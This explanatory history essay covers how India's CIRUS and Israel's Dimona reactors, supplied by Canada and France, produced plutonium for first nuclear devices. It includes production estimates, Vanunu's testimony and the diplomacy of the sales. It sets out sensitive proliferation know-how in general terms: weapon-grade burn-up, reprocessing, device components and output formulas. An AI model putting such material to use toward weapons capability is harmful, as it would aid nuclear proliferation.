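# Foreign-supplied reactors as shortcuts to plutonium in India and Israel

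## What a plutonium bomb programme has to build

India and Israel both made the plutonium for their first nuclear devices in reactors that foreign governments had supplied. In practice, bomb-makers use either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which has a much higher proportion of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium. Both are fissile materials, meaning they can sustain the fast chain reaction of a bomb. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a state that wants it has to make it in a reactor and then extract it chemically from the used fuel.

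Canada agreed in the mid-1950s to supply India with a reactor, CIRUS, partly as foreign aid, and the United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India built its own plant at Trombay, near Bombay, to extract the plutonium. In 1974 it exploded a device that contained plutonium from CIRUS. India had promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, which is why, according to Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986), it insisted on calling the device peaceful.

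Under a secret 1957 agreement, France helped Israel build a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and a plant for extracting the plutonium. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes the plant as a French design with six storeys, all underground, which very few people in either country knew about. Norway sold Israel heavy water. Israel assembled its first nuclear devices just before the June 1967 war, and it has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

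### From uranium to a device

The plutonium route has five stages: fuel, heavy water, a reactor, a separation plant and the device itself.

Natural uranium, as mined, is about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. To turn ore into fuel, a state needs a mine, a mill that concentrates the ore into a powder called yellowcake, a plant that purifies the yellowcake, and a workshop that shapes the uranium into rods and seals them in aluminium or zirconium alloy. *A Plutonium Primer* (Cirincione and Wolfsthal, 2004) lists all of these, along with uranium deposits, as requirements for an independent producer.

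When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three fast neutrons. Slow neutrons are much better at splitting other uranium-235 nuclei, so most reactors contain a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons as they bounce off its atoms. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but absorbs too many of them. Heavy water absorbs fewer because its hydrogen is deuterium, whose nucleus already holds a neutron and seldom takes up another. Only about one hydrogen atom in several thousand is deuterium, so a heavy-water plant has to process a great deal of ordinary water to collect it.

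A reactor converts uranium-238 into plutonium-239. On average, at least one neutron from each fission has to split another uranium-235 nucleus, or the chain reaction dies out. Many of the spare neutrons strike uranium-238 and turn it into uranium-239, which decays with a half-life of about 23 minutes into neptunium-239. This decays into plutonium-239 with a half-life of a little over two days. A reactor first sustains a chain reaction at criticality, but it may not reach full power until years later. The delay matters because plutonium accumulates roughly in proportion to the reactor's heat output, measured in megawatts (thermal).

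How long the fuel stays in the reactor also matters. Plutonium-239 left there keeps absorbing neutrons. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, about 65 percent of those absorptions split the nucleus and the rest produce plutonium-240. This heavier isotope splits spontaneously and releases neutrons, which can start a bomb's chain reaction too early and reduce the explosion. Bomb-makers therefore want weapon-grade plutonium, which is at least about 93 percent plutonium-239, and they get it by removing the fuel early. The fuel's exposure is usually measured by burn-up, the energy drawn from each tonne.

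Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, infer from the testimony of Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, that Israel was discharging fuel at a burn-up of only about 400 megawatt-days per tonne, low enough for weapon-grade plutonium or better. By their calculations, leaving the fuel in until 5,000 megawatt-days per tonne would have reduced plutonium-239's share of the plutonium to about 86 percent.

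Fuel taken out early contains very little plutonium. Vanunu's figures imply about 0.39 grams for every kilogram of uranium. At that concentration, the plutonium for one early bomb, taken here as 5 to 6 kilograms, would be spread through roughly 13 to 15 tonnes of intensely radioactive metal. The fourth stage, a separation plant (also called a reprocessing plant), extracts it. Operators let the fuel cool, carry it to the plant in lead casks and dissolve it in nitric acid. They then separate the plutonium in a series of chemical steps, behind thick walls and lead shielding. Cirincione and Wolfsthal point out that the United States and France declassified detailed information on the chemistry in the 1950s. The engineering remained hard, and almost every state that tried the plutonium route, including India and Israel, looked for outside help. They name North Korea as the exception, since it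 apparently built its separation plant without any.

The fifth stage is weaponisation, which covers designing, testing and assembling a usable device from the fissile material. Workers convert the plutonium to metal and shape it into a core. They add chemical explosives that squeeze the core from all sides, a layer that reflects escaping neutrons back, electronics that fire the explosives together, and a neutron source that starts the chain reaction at the right instant. This must all happen in a tiny fraction of a second, before the heat of the first fissions blows the core apart. Estimates of how much plutonium a device takes vary. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, uses 8 kilograms as its threshold for concern. That figure allows for manufacturing losses and would raise the fuel requirement by about half.

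### Why natural uranium and heavy water

A state without an enrichment plant has little choice of fuel. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water as a moderator, which requires fuel with extra uranium-235. A state that could enrich its own fuel would already be some way towards a uranium bomb. If a state buys enriched fuel abroad, the supplier can stop deliveries.

Natural uranium avoids both difficulties, provided the moderator absorbs so few neutrons that 0.7 percent uranium-235 is enough to sustain a chain reaction. The Office of Technology Assessment names two suitable moderators, heavy water and ultra-pure graphite. CIRUS was a version of a Canadian heavy-water reactor and Dimona drew on a French one, so India and Israel took the moderator that came with the design on offer. Low absorption also leaves more neutrons to make plutonium. According to *Exporting Disaster*, a critical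 history of Canada's reactor sales, heavy-water reactors were already well known at the time to be efficient plutonium producers.

The French reactor used as the model for Dimona ran on slightly enriched uranium, but Dimona's designers switched to natural uranium. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin quote the explanation that Dimona's director, Manes Pratt, gave to American visitors in 1961: Israel wanted to produce "as much as possible within their own borders." A state that avoids enriched fuel in this way still has to find tonnes of heavy water, but that dependence is easier to manage. A reactor uses up its fuel and needs more, whereas it loses heavy water only slowly, so one large shipment can keep it running for years.

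### Why fissile material sets the pace

Producing the fissile material is the first big task in a weapons programme and, in the judgement of the Office of Technology Assessment, the most difficult. It is also likely to cost many times as much as designing and making the rest of the weapon. The reactor cannot start without fuel and heavy water, the separation plant has nothing to process until the reactor has run for months, and nobody can cast a core until the plant has produced plutonium. Weapon designers can do calculations, test explosives and build electronics before there is any plutonium in the country, as Iraq's did before 1991. The first device is ready only when both the plutonium and the rest of the weapon are, and in early programmes the plutonium has usually come last.

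Israel fits this pattern well. According to Cohen and Burr, it began producing weapon-grade plutonium by 1966 and assembled two or three devices in the late spring of 1967, so the design work can hardly have been far behind. India is an exception, because its test came about ten years after its separation plant opened. A shortage of plutonium cannot explain all of that delay, since the decision to build and explode a device came late. The rule therefore needs the word "usually". It also reflects some hindsight, because the principles of weapon design were far more widely known in 1993, when it was drawn up, than when Indian and Israeli physicists began work.

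According to the same study, a full-scale home-built programme can cost 10 to 50 times as much as one that aims at a bomb or two and proceeds openly or with foreign technical assistance. The range is hard to use as a measure of what foreign assistance saves, because it also reflects differences in secrecy and size.

### When a research reactor is a production reactor

Every reactor that contains uranium-238 makes plutonium. Research reactors supply neutrons for testing materials, making medical isotopes and training staff, while production reactors use them to turn uranium-238 into plutonium. A research reactor that runs on natural uranium and produces enough heat can serve either purpose, depending largely on how the operators run it and what they do with the used fuel.

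A research reactor has an advantage over a power station for making weapon-grade plutonium, which requires frequent fuel changes. In many power stations, each change means a shutdown and lost electricity. A research reactor does not supply electricity, and its operators can plausibly say that experiments require them to change the fuel often.

Dimona shows how small the step is from a research reactor to one that produces plutonium for weapons. Its builders kept the general design of EL-3, a French research reactor for testing materials under intense neutron bombardment, and optimised it for plutonium. When David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, told parliament in December 1960 that Dimona was a research reactor for "the needs of industry, agriculture, health and science", nothing visible from outside disproved him. India's CIRUS reactor did real research and also supplied plutonium for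 the 1974 device.

A separation plant is much better evidence of intent. Because an American intelligence report of December 1960 listed such a plant at Dimona, Cohen and Burr take the report as a finding that the site was for weapons. But governments in those years expected uranium to run short and planned to use plutonium as reactor fuel, so a country could give a civilian reason for separating it.

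### Promises and inspections

Suppliers had two ways of dealing with this ambiguity. The weaker was a peaceful-use pledge, the buyer's written promise not to use the supplied equipment or material for weapons, sometimes with a right to inspect. India gave such a pledge for CIRUS and its heavy water, and Israeli officials told the Americans that the same kind of agreement with France covered Dimona.

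The stronger of the two was safeguards, which are inspections and accounting that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements, put seals on stores and leave cameras running between visits. Safeguards do not physically stop a diversion, but they raise the chance that others will find out in time to react, and the fear of discovery is meant to deter it.

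The international version of this system came too late for either sale. Canada settled the CIRUS deal before the IAEA existed. France and Israel made their agreement in 1957, and although the IAEA's Statute entered into force that July, the new agency had no inspectors to send. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) dates the agency's first safeguards document to 1961 and its first inspection to 1962. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, entered into force in 1970, when both reactors were already running. Neither India nor Israel has joined it. The IAEA still applies safeguards in the two countries only to particular facilities and materials, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It has never monitored Dimona.

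### What buying a stage is worth

A follower, meaning a state or firm trying to reach a capability others already have, can build each stage or buy it. Buying is quicker, but time saved on one stage may not shorten the whole programme by as much. In an invented example, a state needs eight years to build a reactor and five to build a separation plant, and works on both at once. Buying a reactor that is ready in four years saves only three years on the bomb, because the separation plant still takes five. Buying only the separation plant saves nothing, because the reactor still takes eight. Buying both could save more than three years, but only if the weapon design is also ready in under five.

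India bought the reactor and built the separation plant; Israel had French help with both. How many years did each of them save?

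## How much plutonium the two reactors could make

CIRUS and Dimona were small compared with a power station, but once running, either could make enough plutonium for a bomb in roughly a year.

A reactor's yearly plutonium output in grams is roughly its thermal power in megawatts, times its full-power days, times about 0.9 to 1 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. A megawatt-day is the heat a one-megawatt reactor gives off in a day. Full-power days convert a year's running into the equivalent time at full power, so 200 days at half power count as 100. Engineers often use the capacity factor instead, which is the year's heat output as a share of what the reactor would produce by running at full power all year.

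The figure of 0.9 to 1 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day comes from counting neutrons. A reactor splits about a gram of uranium-235 to produce one megawatt-day of heat. In a good heavy-water reactor, uranium-238 captures about nine of the neutrons not needed to sustain the chain reaction for every ten fissions, and these captures produce plutonium-239. An atom of plutonium-239 weighs almost the same as one of uranium-235, so the reactor makes a little under a gram of plutonium for each gram of uranium it splits.

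CIRUS had a thermal power of 40 megawatts. Running at full power all year and making 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, it would have produced about 13 kg. Reactors stop for refuelling, repairs and experiments, and at 50 to 80 percent of capacity CIRUS would have made 6.6 to 10.5 kg a year, enough for one to two bombs. For Dimona's early years, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin assume 39 megawatts, 270 full-power days a year and 0.98 grams per megawatt-day, which gives 10.3 kg a year, enough for about two bombs. Dimona's official power is 26 megawatts, which would have yielded nearly 7 kg a year on the same assumptions.

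### Low burn-up and the uranium it uses

The uranium a reactor uses in a year, which the rule leaves out, equals the year's heat output divided by the burn-up. At about 400 megawatt-days per tonne, Dimona needed some 27 tonnes a year. Its core held less than 9 tonnes, so the operators would have had to replace all the fuel three times a year. Each load would have spent three months in the reactor, and unloading, refuelling and restarting would have taken about another month. At 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne, the same heat would have needed between 10 and 11 tonnes.

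According to Rajaraman's *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* (2008), India ran CIRUS at about that higher burn-up. Each tonne of fuel then contains about 0.9 kg of plutonium, so a bomb's worth takes 6 or 7 tonnes, roughly half of what Dimona needed. The plutonium from CIRUS was still weapon-grade, so Israel was using more uranium and reprocessing more used fuel than weapon-grade plutonium required.

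Plutonium output falls much more slowly than fuel use as burn-up rises, so the main drawback of keeping burn-up low enough for weapon-grade plutonium is that it takes far more uranium. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin calculated that at Dimona in the 1980s, raising the burn-up from about 450 to 5,000 megawatt-days per tonne would have cut fuel use from 51 tonnes a year to under 5. Plutonium output would have dropped by only 20 to 25 percent, though the plutonium would no longer have been weapon-grade.

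### What CIRUS made

Neither India nor Israel publishes production figures, so the totals that follow are outside estimates. *The Inaccessible Archive*, by the physicist Ramana, explains that the power of India's reactors and the capacity of its separation plant are public, but these give only a maximum for plutonium output. A closer estimate would require knowing how often CIRUS stopped and for how long, which is not public. Ramana has not tried to see the operating records and doubts that he would succeed. In 2007 he and a colleague, J. Y. Suchitra, used India's freedom-of-information law to ask two state nuclear bodies for cost figures on a new reactor, including the cost of transporting its used fuel. Both refused, citing a clause that protects national security and other state interests, and the appeals failed.

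Rajaraman filled the gap by assuming that CIRUS ran at 70 percent of capacity from 1963 to 1991, at 60 percent until it closed for refurbishment in 1997, and at 70 percent again from 2004. The reactor had reached criticality in 1960, but early faults delayed full operation until 1963. His assumptions give about 9 kg of plutonium in a normal year and a total of 342 kg by the start of 2008. He warned that the true output could be lower if the reactor had run less well than outsiders knew.

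The *Global Fissile Material Report 2010*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, gives lower figures for CIRUS. Indian officials had claimed an availability factor of over 70 percent for the reactor, but availability measures only the share of time a reactor can run, regardless of its power level. On the rare occasions when officials also gave power levels, the capacity factor was 40 to 50 percent. The panel therefore used capacity factors of 40 and 65 percent, which gave 4.4 and 7.1 kg of plutonium a year.

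These figures also imply a yield of about 0.75 grams per megawatt-day, lower than Rajaraman's. The panel had modelled several types of production reactor and found the CIRUS type the least efficient. CIRUS cooled its fuel with ordinary water, which absorbed neutrons that could have made plutonium. The simple rule therefore slightly overestimates CIRUS's output.

CIRUS closed permanently at the end of 2010 after about 42 years of full operation, excluding the six-year refurbishment. At the panel's rates, it would have made roughly 185 to 300 kg of plutonium, enough for about thirty to sixty early bombs. Rajaraman's assumptions, carried through to the closure, would give about 370 kg. The panel's range is the better guide because it is based on CIRUS's own design and on the little that officials have said about how hard the reactors ran. Estimates of India's whole military stock do not narrow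 that range. *India's Stocks of Civil and Military Plutonium and Highly Enriched Uranium* (Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini, 2015) puts the stock at 550 kg at the end of 2014, with a range of 375 to 750 kg, and much of it came from Dhruva, a larger reactor that India built later.

At the panel's production rates, CIRUS would have made between 48 and 78 kg of plutonium by the end of 1973, a few months before the test, though some of it was still in used fuel. The firmest evidence of how much India had separated is PURNIMA, an experimental reactor of 1972 that used 22 kg of plutonium, which CIRUS would have needed three to five years to make. India later dismantled PURNIMA, and the panel assumes that India recovered all the plutonium and put some of it into the 1974 device, which used 5 to 7 kg. So India had separated about four bombs' worth by the early 1970s, whichever estimate of how much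 CIRUS ran is right.

### Vanunu's figures for Dimona

Much of what outsiders know about Dimona's output comes from Vanunu, who worked there from November 1976 to October 1985, part of the time in the separation plant. On two nights in September 1985 he secretly took about sixty photographs, and the following January he left Israel with the pictures and his notes. The London *Sunday Times* published his account on 5 October 1986. By then Israeli agents had kidnapped him and taken him back to Israel, where a court later tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

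Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin estimate the plutonium output from Mordechai Vanunu's description of Unit 14, one step in the separation plant. Dissolved fuel passed through it at a standard rate of 20.9 litres an hour, and each litre contained 450 grams of uranium and 170 to 180 milligrams of plutonium. The plant ran day and night for 242 days a year and closed for maintenance from July to October. At 175 milligrams per litre, this gives 21.2 kg of plutonium a year, which they round down to 20 kg to allow for interruptions.

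The same description shows how much fuel the reactor held. With 0.39 grams of plutonium in each kilogram of uranium, making 20 kg of plutonium a year took about 51 tonnes of uranium. Vanunu said that fuel stayed in the reactor for three months. At three loads a year, the core held about 17 tonnes at a time, twice as much as the original design could hold.

### How Dimona's output grew

The two researchers based that original design on notes by two American scientists, Ulysses Staebler and Jesse Croach, who spent a day at Dimona in May 1961. The notes give the thickness of the fuel rods (3.56 cm), the distance between them (13.5 cm), the size of the reactor vessel and the number of rod positions. These figures imply a core of about 8.5 tonnes. It is unclear whether the visitors checked any of the numbers or only wrote down what their hosts told them.

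The computer model starts with a single fuel rod and the heavy water around it, repeated endlessly in all directions. It simulates very large numbers of neutrons to find how often they split nuclei or turn uranium-238 into plutonium. It then updates the fuel's composition and repeats the simulation to calculate how much plutonium has built up at each level of burn-up.

Vanunu had described the rods as "two inches" thick. Rods of about 5 cm hold twice as much uranium as the original ones and fit in the same vessel, so they explain the 17 tonnes. From this and other reports, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin reconstructed three periods:

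| Period | Thermal power | Uranium-235 in fuel | Uranium in core | Plutonium per megawatt-day | Plutonium per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1964–1970 | 39 MW | 0.71% (natural) | 8.9 tonnes | 0.98 g | 10 kg |
| About 1971–1976 | 71 MW | 0.95% | 17.1 tonnes | 1.04 g | 20 kg |
| About 1977–1986 | 86 MW | 1.5% | 17.1 tonnes | 0.86 g | 20 kg |

The report that power rose to about 70 megawatts in the early 1970s comes from unnamed American officials. More power means more heat from the fuel, but burn-up was still very low when Vanunu worked there, so the researchers infer that Israel had put more uranium in the core and kept the three-month cycle. Thicker rods leave less heavy water between them, and in the model natural uranium no longer works. The fuel has to be slightly enriched, to 0.95 percent uranium-235. The researchers were surprised to find that plutonium output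 per megawatt-day rose slightly.

By Vanunu's time Israel was also putting lithium in the reactor to make tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of a fission bomb. The researchers connect this with an effort to enlarge and improve the arsenal after the 1973 war. Lithium absorbs neutrons, so the fuel has to be richer still, and each megawatt-day yields less plutonium. To keep making 20 kg a year, the reactor had to run at 86 megawatts.

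The figures for 1977 to 1986 are closely consistent, although several come from the same witness. Those for 1971 to 1976 are weaker, because Vanunu was absent for nearly all of that time and the researchers assumed that the plutonium concentration he reported also applied to those years. The source of the enriched fuel is also a problem. Vanunu, who had no access to that part of the site, said that enrichment at Dimona began between 1979 and 1981, long after the reactor would have needed its first 0.95 percent fuel. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin mention an unproven allegation that Israel obtained weapon-grade uranium from an American fuel plant in the 1960s. They calculate that 300 kg of it, diluted with natural uranium, would have fueled Dimona for just over two of the six years from 1971 to 1976.

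### The claim of 40 kilograms a year

The *Sunday Times* reported a much higher output, 40 kg a year, which it estimated was enough for ten bombs. This figure came from another part of Vanunu's account, in which he said the plant made nine 130-gram buttons of plutonium metal a week. Over a working year of nearly 35 weeks, that adds up to 40 kg. He also mentioned flow rates of up to 35 litres an hour in Unit 14, and the top rate would give about 36 kg a year.

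The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, accepted the 40 kg figure and estimated that Dimona could have made up to 870 kg by the end of 1994. The lower rates in the table, continued to the same date, give about 550 kg. Glaser had once allowed for the higher output. In *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor*, he and Miller calculated that 36 kg a year would need a power of about 140 megawatts and used that as a hypothetical maximum. They considered whether the plant had been working through a backlog of used fuel, but this could not fully explain such a high rate throughout Vanunu's eight years.

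In 2021 Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin concluded that 40 kg was most likely wrong. They suggested that some of the buttons may have contained old plutonium, which Israel was recasting for new weapon designs without Vanunu knowing. This is plausible but unconfirmed. Their stronger argument is that the reactor could hardly have held enough fuel. At the plutonium concentration Vanunu reported, producing 36 kg would require about 92 tonnes of uranium a year. With three loads a year, the core would have to hold 31 tonnes, more than three times what the original design allowed.

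### Cooling towers and the total

Even 86 megawatts is open to doubt. Higher power requires more cooling, but Dimona's cooling towers look the same in an American spy satellite's picture from 1971 and a commercial image from February 2021. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin say that Israel could have replaced the heat exchangers and the equipment inside the towers, or installed another cooling system. They accept that public information cannot settle the question, and assume that the upgrades were possible. They also did not calculate whether the coolant could have carried enough heat away from the thicker rods. The International Panel on Fissile Materials quotes a French account that says the cooling ducts were three times larger than a 24-megawatt reactor needed. This makes about 70 megawatts easier to believe, but gives less support to 86. Glaser and Miller estimate that Dimona had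 made only about 500 kg of plutonium by 2010 if its power never exceeded 40 megawatts, though they thought this scenario highly unlikely.

No testimony like Vanunu's covers the years after 1986. At a steady 20 kg a year, the total would have reached 1,070 kg by the end of 2020. The 2021 study treats this as an upper limit, because Israel may have had all the plutonium it wanted by about 1987 and then run the reactor mainly for tritium, which decays by 5.5 percent a year and needs replacing. The total is 830 kg if plutonium output halved in 1997, and 730 kg if it halved in 1987. The published estimate is 830 kg, plus or minus 100 kg. The margin is a judgement about which scenarios to cover, and the study says that definite error bars cannot be given. At 5 kg each, the plutonium would be enough for 150 to 190 warheads, about twice the 80 to 85 that independent analysts estimate Israel has.

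The disagreements over cooling towers and buttons affect estimates of the size of Israel's later arsenal much more than the date of its first bombs. From 1964 to the end of 1966, Dimona would have made about 31 kg of plutonium at 39 megawatts, or 21 kg at the official 26 megawatts. The two or three devices of 1967 would have needed between 10 and 18 kg.

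## Canada's reactor for India

India got the CIRUS reactor through a foreign-aid programme, the Colombo Plan. Commonwealth governments launched the plan in 1950 and 1951 to raise living standards in South and Southeast Asia, and each donor made its own agreements with recipient countries. Canada joined in early 1951 with C$25 million for the first year. About half of its aid under the plan in the 1950s went to India, according to the historian Jill Campbell-Miller, whose chapter in Donaghy and Webster's *A Samaritan State Revisited* draws on Canadian archives.

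Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, wanted to join for diplomatic, humanitarian and strategic reasons. His cabinet colleagues worried about the cost but came to support the idea as the Cold War grew more tense. Canada had never before paid to develop another country's economy in peacetime, and its officials returned to their wartime habit of spending the money on Canadian goods and services. They liked large, visible projects, and in 1951 told an Indian diplomat to choose ones that "would bear a distinctive Canadian stamp". India did not always comply. In 1952 it asked for all of the next year's aid in wheat while Canada insisted on machinery, and the dispute delayed the programme by a year.

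A reactor suited both governments because Canada could show off an advanced design of its own and India wanted the technology. Canadian officials had different views on aid. *The Mind of Modernity*, Campbell-Miller's dissertation, contrasts Nik Cavell, who ran the aid programme from Ottawa and wanted it to match Canadian goods and expertise to India's needs, with Escott Reid, the high commissioner in New Delhi, who thought India's economic needs should come before Canada's domestic priorities. Reid signed the reactor agreement.

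### Bhabha's search for a supplier

Homi Bhabha, the Cambridge-trained physicist who ran India's nuclear programme, needed a visible result. In March 1951 an Indian minister said that an "atomic pile", an old term for a reactor, would be set up soon. Three years later India still had none, and Meghnad Saha, a physicist and member of parliament, was publicly accusing the atomic energy commission of doing nothing. *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar, 2022) describes Bhabha's strategy as dealing with many foreign partners at once to keep India's choices open. He already had an agreement with France to develop a reactor moderated by beryllium, but that design was unproven.

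In the summer of 1954 Bhabha wrote to Edwin Plowden, chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, offering to sell Britain 100 tons of thorium nitrate made from Indian minerals. He also asked for technical advice on building a heavy-water reactor of about 5 megawatts, but Plowden was not keen to supply one. CIRUS, the reactor Canada supplied, was eight times as powerful. If India had built the smaller reactor and run it as hard as outsiders think it ran CIRUS, it would have made less than a kilogram of plutonium a year, and enough for a bomb would have taken at least about six years.

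Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state company that developed Canada's reactors, began talks with Bhabha's department in late 1954. It wanted to enter India's reactor market, and Bhabha already knew Wilfrid Lewis, who directed Canada's atomic energy research. AECL also had competitors. In December 1953 President Eisenhower had promised to share civilian nuclear technology under the slogan "Atoms for Peace", and British and Canadian agencies were looking for buyers for reactors developed from their wartime work.

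Bhabha knew that the reactor could help India make bombs, but his public statements do not show that he had decided to use it that way. In 1955, opening a United Nations conference in Geneva, he told the delegates that nuclear power would spread fissile material to many nations, and that making bombs from it was "but a relatively small step". Sarkar argues that India's nuclear leaders deliberately chose technologies that served both civilian and military ends. A heavy-water reactor fits that reading, but it was also a sensible purchase for a country that wanted a research reactor and had no enrichment plant.

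### Dates and cost

Some accounts date the sale to 1956 and others to 1954, when talks had only begun. Pearson made the formal offer at a Colombo Plan meeting in Singapore, held from 17 to 21 October 1955 according to *Colombo Plan Meeting in Singapore* (1955), a paper by Australia's Department of External Affairs. A newspaper report of 20 October, *Asian Atom Institute*, describes the offer as a reactor in India for the use of all the plan's Asian members. At the same session, the head of the American delegation said his country was ready to give the region a research institute with its own reactor.

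The two governments signed the agreement on 28 April 1956, according to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), a summary of its terms. Canada agreed to pay the external costs of designing and manufacturing the reactor and supervising its installation, and to send experts and train Indian staff. India would provide the site and local labour and materials. The agreement limited the reactor to peaceful purposes. It did not settle whether the fuel would come from Canada or India, which the two sides had to decide before the reactor was ready to run. Campbell-Miller writes that Canada signed "uneasily", and only once it was clear that India would not go ahead without concessions on how the fuel was managed.

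By the usual account, the reactor cost about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million. These figures come from Dianuke's *Exporting Disaster* (2016), a reprint of a 1996 report by the anti-nuclear campaigner David Martin. *The Atomic Energy Establishment Trombay*, an Indian handout from about January 1959, gives a total of £5.3 million, with £2.75 million from Canada. At the exchange rate of the time, that is between $14 million and $15 million, with nearly $8 million from Canada. The estimate may have risen later, since construction had about eighteen months left and Canadian files record overruns, but the two totals may also not cover the same items. Both sources put Canada's share at slightly more than half. A press report, *Colombo Plan Aid*, says Canada budgeted $26.4 million for all its Colombo Plan aid in 1955–56. Canada's $9.5 million for the reactor, spread over several years,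 equals more than a third of that.

### Apsara

On 4 August 1956, just over three months after the signing, India started up Apsara, a reactor it had built itself at Trombay. It was the first reactor in Asia outside the Soviet Union, and Bhabha's team had settled its design only about a year earlier. Apsara was a swimming-pool reactor, in which the fuel hangs in a deep tank of ordinary water that slows the neutrons, carries off the heat and shields the staff. It cost £260,000, about a twentieth of the price of CIRUS.

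Indian engineers certainly built Apsara, but with foreign help. Sarkar found that the British authority had supplied engineering drawings, technical data and six kilograms of enriched uranium fuel in late 1954, and that India imported valves and other parts. France also provided enriched uranium. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Powering the Nation* (2005), an official history that puts great weight on self-reliance, says Indians designed, fabricated and commissioned the whole system, including the controls. "Designed" is too strong, because the reactor began as a set of British drawings.

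The speed also led to defects. *Recollections from my Service in the Indian Nuclear Energy Programme*, a memoir by the engineer Char, describes a pool that leaked "profusely all over" and water so cloudy that nobody could see the fuel. The team had to shut the reactor down, dismantle it, force cement into the concrete and paint the walls with epoxy, which took about a year. Char blames a political wish to be first in Asia. He remembers Nehru, the prime minister, inaugurating the reactor after the repairs. That is hard to reconcile with Sarkar's date of January 1957, so the repairs may have overlapped the ceremony. But Char worked on the repairs himself and had no obvious reason to invent a failure by his own team.

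Apsara could not make a useful amount of plutonium, since its power never exceeded 1 megawatt. It was useful for training, and it showed that in 1956 an Indian team could build a small reactor from someone else's drawings, with imported fuel, and get it working properly after a second attempt. CIRUS was forty times as powerful and needed a pressure-tight building, a large cooling plant and fuel that could withstand a far more intense flow of neutrons.

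### From Chalk River to Trombay

Canada supplied a modified copy of NRX, a heavy-water reactor that had run since 1947 at Chalk River, Ontario. According to Martin's report, Canada had built NRX to make plutonium for the American weapons programme, so India received a plutonium-producing design labelled a research reactor. The design was partly French in origin, because the physicists Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, who helped develop it, had worked on heavy water in Paris before joining the wartime project in Montreal.

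The core of CIRUS stood in a calandria, an upright aluminium tank with aluminium tubes running through it from top to bottom. Rods of natural uranium metal, sealed in aluminium, sat inside the tubes. Heavy water filled the space around the tubes and slowed the neutrons, while pumps drove ordinary water down through them to cool the fuel. Two rings of graphite around the tank bounced escaping neutrons back, and beyond these lay a cast-iron shield and thick concrete. (Sarkar calls CIRUS a pressurised heavy-water reactor, but that is the type Canada later sold for power stations, which also uses heavy water as the coolant. The department's description is the better guide here.)

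Operators controlled the power by raising or lowering the heavy water level, because fuel above the surface contributed little to the chain reaction. In an emergency they could drop six rods of boron carbide, a strong neutron absorber, into the core and drain the heavy water into a separate tank.

The NRX design had to change for Trombay, which had little fresh water and was next to Bombay. Chalk River lay in thinly populated country beside the Ottawa River, so NRX drew in fresh water, passed it over the fuel once and discharged it. Trombay had plenty of seawater, but it would have corroded the reactor's aluminium, so the engineers split the cooling into two circuits. Purified fresh water circulated through the core in a closed loop. In heat exchangers, it passed its heat through metal tubes to seawater, which came in from the bay along an intake bridge and flowed straight out again.

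The closed loop also needed a reserve of water in case the pumps failed, because used fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. The designers put a round "ball tank" holding 4,000 cubic metres of water high above the reactor. If the pumps stopped, the reactor would shut itself down and water from the ball tank would flow by gravity through the core into an underground tank. Other pumps with an emergency power supply could then lift it back.

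The second change was a domed steel shell, built to keep radioactive gases away from the city if the reactor had an accident. *Canada/India Atom Plant*, the script of a newsreel about the signing, describes it as airtight, 135 feet high and 120 feet across, or about 41 by 37 metres.

### Who made the fuel

Canada designed the reactor and supplied its main equipment. India did most of the work on site, and its technicians trained at Chalk River on NRX, the reactor theirs was copied from. Bhabha also wanted India to make fuel for the reactor. The Atomic Fuels Division at Trombay made its first fuel rod in June 1959, and Canada tested two Indian rods in NRX. The department's history claims that they were the best rods ever used there. India made half the rods for the first loading and Canada supplied the rest.

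Canadian officials were less confident. In April 1960 Harry Williamson, of the Canadian embassy in Washington, showed an American diplomat a letter that Canada's high commissioner had sent to Nehru that February. According to the summary in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960), Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and the two sides would give "special consideration" to Indian ones. Williamson explained that without an agreement, the Indians would have finished the reactor without Canada and loaded it entirely with their own fuel. The Canadians feared that the reactor would then fail and damage Canada's prestige. They settled so that Canadian advisers would stay and Canadian fuel would be in the core, at least for the start-up.

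Williamson had a reason to stress the danger, because he was defending weak terms on inspection to an American who disliked them. The department's praise for its rods rests on a test of only two. Still, his explanation shows that by early 1960 Canadian officials believed India could complete the reactor without them, whether or not they thought it would run well. They had also lost much of their bargaining power. Williamson said that AECL's president had negotiated the terms with Bhabha before Canada's foreign ministry knew about them, and that by then Canada was too deeply involved to insist on better ones.

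### A slow start

According to the 1956 newsreel script, the reactor would be running in two years, but it took more than four. Canadian files describe cost overruns and long delays, and some of the trouble was on the Canadian side. AECL dismissed its project manager in India, and in 1958 one of its representatives admitted to the high commissioner that the man had lacked "sufficient training and experience" and that the company had not checked his background properly. The department's history gives the impression that construction went smoothly, so the Canadian archives are the better source for these years.

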